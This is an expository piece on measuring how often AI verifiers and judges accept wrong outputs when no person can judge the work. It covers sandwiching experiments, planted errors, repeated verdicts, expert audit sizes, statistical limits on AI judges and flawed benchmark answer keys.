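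A program can at least test whether a verdict is stable. The order of two research proposals affected models' judgements of them, so a health service could use a program to reorder the options or change the names of the towns and check whether the advice changes. If it does, the advice is unreliable, but stable advice may still be wrong.

A different model's objections are more useful than its approval because an objection can give people something specific to check. Someone who opposes closing the ward has little reason to reconsider just because two models from different companies both support it. But if one of them objects that the nearest ambulance would be an hour away from one village, people can check that on a map.

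## How can a verifier be tested on work no person can judge?

To measure a verifier's false-accept rate, someone has to know which outputs are wrong. Nobody knows this for work that no person can judge, which is where an accurate verifier would be most valuable. Researchers therefore measure error rates on questions with known answers and assume that the same rates hold for work nobody can judge. That assumption rests on four premises.

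| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The reference answers are right | Experts make mistakes, and automatic tests can reject working programs |
| The test contains the errors that the generator makes in use | The test contains mostly slips, but in use the generator mostly makes conceptual mistakes |
| The verifier catches each kind of error as often in use as in the test | The verifier can solve the test questions itself, but not the harder ones |
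| Both systems behave in use as they did in the test | One of them saw the answers in training, or can tell a test from real use |

Suppose a verifier passes 5% of calculation slips and 60% of conceptual mistakes. If slips make up 90% of the errors in the test, its measured false-accept rate is 10.5%. If slips make up only 30% of the errors in harder work, the rate rises to 43.5%, although the verifier is no worse at catching either kind. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns of bias when a judge performs unevenly across the material, and its method lets the judge's error rates differ between groups of outputs. This helps only if someone can estimate, or at least bound, those rates for each group.

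### Novices in place of experts

Researchers can imitate the problem by choosing work that experts can judge and having novices oversee the model without the experts' help. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the novices and that of the experts. The novices use the oversight method under study until they are convinced that the model's work is reliable. The experts then check whether the novices were right.

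Anthropic's 2022 trial with an unreliable chat model was an early, simplified version of this kind of test. On exam questions from many subjects, the model alone and unaided participants each scored 57%, participants who could consult the model scored 75%, and experts were estimated to score 90%. The researchers used existing answer keys instead of experts to score the answers. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. People overseeing a superhuman system could not learn this way. The researchers excluded two of the ten participants because they did better alone than the model did.

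The trial also measured whether participants knew when to trust their answers. Their combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Participants had become more accurate but could not reliably tell when an answer was safe to use, which a real overseer also needs to be able to do.

A method that succeeds in one sandwiching test may fail in another. Participants in the 2022 trial said it helped to use tactics such as asking for individual facts first and questioning the model about each option separately. Recchia and colleagues taught these tactics to the participants in their first experiment, who still did no better than the model alone. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) again uses experts as evaluators. In its software tasks, users steer a strong model although they can't fully specify or check what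 they want, and experts evaluate how closely the result matches the users' intentions.

An AI verifier can take the novices' place. For example, a small model can question a larger one about problems that experts have solved. This kind of test can show that a verifier works on a generator with more knowledge than it has, but not that the gap between experts and a superhuman system resembles the gap between novices and experts.

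### Easier problems and later answers

Another approach is to test the verifier on an easier version of the task. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They wanted AI verifiers to screen models' answers to these questions, but had no answer key. They therefore tested the verifiers on Humanity's Last Exam, which has known answers, then checked that the results held on 30 answered questions chosen by the same criteria as the 500.

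The results did carry over, but someone had been able to answer each of the 30 questions, unlike the 500. Thirty questions are also too few for a precise estimate. If a verifier passes 3 of 30 wrong answers, its true false-accept rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

Testers can measure how often a verifier misses errors at several levels of difficulty, then extrapolate to harder work. If it misses 4% of the errors in 10-step proofs, 6% in 20-step proofs and 9% in 40-step proofs, the rate grows by half each time the length doubles, so a reasonable guess for 80 steps is 13.5%. The guess fails if longer proofs contain different kinds of error. Testers also have to vary the generator's strength, because Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more of a strong generator's errors.

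Some questions that nobody can answer today will be answered later, so researchers can record a verifier's verdicts now and score them then. In Nie and colleagues' study, the best model's answers passed the AI screening on 15% of the questions, and human reviewers have already confirmed some of those answers. Unlike the easier substitutes, this method tests the verifier on questions that were unsolved when it gave its verdict. But the questions that people settle are probably easier than those that stay open, and developers may have replaced the verifier by the time the answers arrive.

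Whether a question was really open also matters. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI systems and then experts went through 700 mathematical conjectures listed as open. They classed 13 as addressed, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature. If a model had read one of those solutions, testing it on that conjecture would measure its memory instead of its judgement.

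A program can immediately check a proposed solution to a few open problems because they ask for a specific object, such as a set of numbers with some property. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the vast majority of open problems instead ask for a proof of a general statement, so they can't be checked this way. The checking programs can also be faulty. In July 2026, the organisers of a benchmark that uses such programs removed two problems because the programs for checking them might have missed correct solutions.

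### Planted errors

Researchers can test a verifier by inserting errors into a piece of work and counting how many it finds. This is possible even with a 500-page proof that nobody has read, since whoever reversed an inequality on page 212 knows that the new step doesn't follow. A verifier that misses many planted errors is unreliable.

Finding every planted error is much weaker evidence that the verifier is good. People can plant only errors they can think of, and a planted error usually clashes with the sound work around it. The generator's own errors often don't clash this way, and the verifier may make the same ones. Tsui found that a model that can correct planted errors may still miss most of the errors it made itself.

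Suppose an engineer plants 100 errors in a large program, and the verifier finds 80 of them plus 40 that the generator made. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the generator made about 50 errors and about 10 remain. If the verifier finds only 20% of the generator's errors, the generator made about 200 and about 160 remain. The verifier's report is the same in both cases, so the engineer can't tell from it how many errors remain.

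Han therefore recommends measuring the false-accept rate on the generator's own wrong outputs, not on artificial errors or another system's errors. This still requires ground truth, because someone has to identify which outputs are wrong.

### Repeated verdicts on the same errors

Researchers can also use a collection of the generator's wrong outputs to measure how much a second check would add. They run the verifier twice on each output, with some randomness in its answers, and count how often it passes the output both times. Suppose the false-accept rate $a$ is 30%.

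| Verdicts on 1,000 wrong outputs | If the checks are independent | If their correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 153 |
| One passes | 420 | 294 |
| Neither passes | 490 | 553 |

A single check passes 300 wrong outputs in either case, so one verdict per output can't distinguish them. With two, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\Pr(\text{both pass}) - a^2}{a(1-a)} = \frac{0.153 - 0.09}{0.3 \times 0.7} = 0.3.$$

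This is the correlation in Han's model of checks in series, so measuring it helps predict how quickly further checks lose value. Han tried the method on 4,000 simulated outputs with a true correlation of 0.30. Two verdicts per output gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exact estimates. In another simulation, eight verdicts per output were enough to predict the share of correct answers among those passing five checks to within about 0.1 percentage points. Han knew of no such measurement on a real generator and verifier.

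Repeated verdicts are much less informative about blind spots. Han compared a verifier that always passes a certain 10% of wrong outputs with one that passes them 97% of the time. If half of the generator's outputs are correct, the correct share of accepted outputs can't exceed 91% with the first verifier but has no ceiling with the second. With five verdicts per output, the two verifiers look almost the same, because an output that passes 97% of the time passes five checks in a row 86% of the time. Researchers need many more verdicts to tell them apart. An output that passes 97% of the time passes 50 checks in a row only 22% of the time, while a wrong output in a blind spot always does.

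Rare blind spots may not appear in the sample. If a blind spot covers 1% of the generator's errors, a random sample of 100 wrong outputs has a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

### How many outputs experts would have to audit

When work is too laborious to check in full but experts can still judge it, they can examine a random sample of the outputs that the verifier accepted. If 1% of accepted outputs contain a serious error, the chance that $n$ of them contain none is $0.99^n$. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

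$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

Experts therefore have to examine 299 outputs and find no serious errors. If the audit is planned to allow one serious error, they would need to examine 473 outputs, or 628 if it allows two. Ruling out a serious error rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 outputs with no serious errors.

Even a verifier that meets the standard will often fail this audit. If the true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, a sample of 299 outputs will include at least one 78% of the time. The calculation assumes that experts notice every serious error. If they notice only 70%, they must find no serious errors in 427 outputs instead of 299.

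Ruling out a false-accept rate of 1% is harder still, because that rate is measured only on wrong outputs. Experts would need 299 wrong outputs, and the verifier must have rejected all of them. If the generator is wrong 5% of the time, experts would have to examine about 6,000 outputs to find that many.

Audits on this scale take a lot of expert time when the work is difficult. First Proof, a challenge that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems in mathematics, used a pool of thirty expert referees for the 39 submissions in its second round, with two or three referees per submission. At that rate, auditing 299 proofs would take roughly 600 to 900 referee reports.

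### Using an AI judge to save expert labels

An AI judge could score thousands of outputs while experts score a few, to correct the judge's bias. Suppose a judge passes 85% of 10,000 outputs. On 200 others, it passes 170 and the experts pass 146, so it is too generous by 12 percentage points. The corrected estimate of the generator's accuracy is 73%. In general, if $\tilde s$ is the judge's score for an output (1 for a pass, 0 for a refusal) and $s$ the experts', the estimate is

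$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j),$$

where the judge alone scores $N$ outputs and both score the other $n$.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much expert effort this can save. They proved that no unbiased method of combining randomly sampled scores can reduce the number of expert labels by more than a factor of

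$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. If the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The factor is then at most two. To match the precision of 1,000 expert labels, a developer would need at least 500, however many outputs the AI judge scores.

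The saving is usually smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of its correct answers and 55% of its wrong ones. A developer would still need about 824 labels instead of 1,000, even though the judge agrees with the experts on 90% of answers. In Dorner and colleagues' main tests, on multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbot replies, the possible saving exceeded half the labels only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

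A judge that usually agrees with experts can still be biased. At 85% agreement, it may overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points. Without expert labels, its scores are guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if the models' true scores differ by more than 30 points.

The limit is looser when checking is much easier than doing the work. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the evaluated model, it can reduce the amount of ground truth needed by up to a factor of 20. Dividing the outputs into groups and sampling from each may also help somewhat. But if the judge is no stronger than the evaluated model, most of the ground truth is still needed, and this is usually the case when the evaluated model is the most capable one available.

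### When the answer key is wrong

All of these methods become unreliable if the ground truth is wrong. Suppose a generator gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, but the answer key marks 5% of those correct answers as wrong. The key then marks 145 answers as wrong, but 45 of them are right. A perfect verifier passes those 45, so it appears to have a false-accept rate of 31%. This distortion grows as generators improve. If the generator gets 990 questions right, the same fault in the key raises the perfect verifier's apparent rate to 83%.

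Experts' own solutions can contain such faults. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations from across theoretical physics. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but the experts who had supplied the problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was right in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

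The researchers found these errors because Astra's answers differed from the key. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had reason to recheck them. Such shared mistakes were possible because some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

Faults like these are common in older physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined 152 apparent model errors on problems from public sources and attributed only four to the model. One grading program gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists corrected the grading and kept 116 of 202 questions.

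On that exam and three of the other five benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which graders had marked every one of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts wrong. They could find correct answers that graders had rejected, but had little chance of finding errors that graders had missed. Their results also cast doubt on tests of verifiers that use the exam as ground truth, including those by Nie and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, because some of the "wrong" answers that verifiers accepted may have been correct.

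Programming tests have similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a set of 500 tasks that engineers had already screened for flaws. OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, had at least six engineers review each, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, but the 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the set is flawed. Some tests required a function to have a particular name that the task never mentioned. Others tested features that the task hadn't asked for. Every leading model OpenAI examined could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so the models had probably seen those tasks in training.

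Using a model to write the answer key makes the test partly circular. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, experts scored 15 of the 54 test items, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The judge's agreement with the key is therefore mostly agreement between models, and all the models in the paper came from one family.

Models can also help find faults in an answer key, with mixed success. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for its flawed predecessor, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while teams of five engineers judged 34.1% broken. The reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete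 solutions pass, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the AI-assisted review in only 4.1%. Both reviews covered only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so neither could find flaws that the filter had missed.
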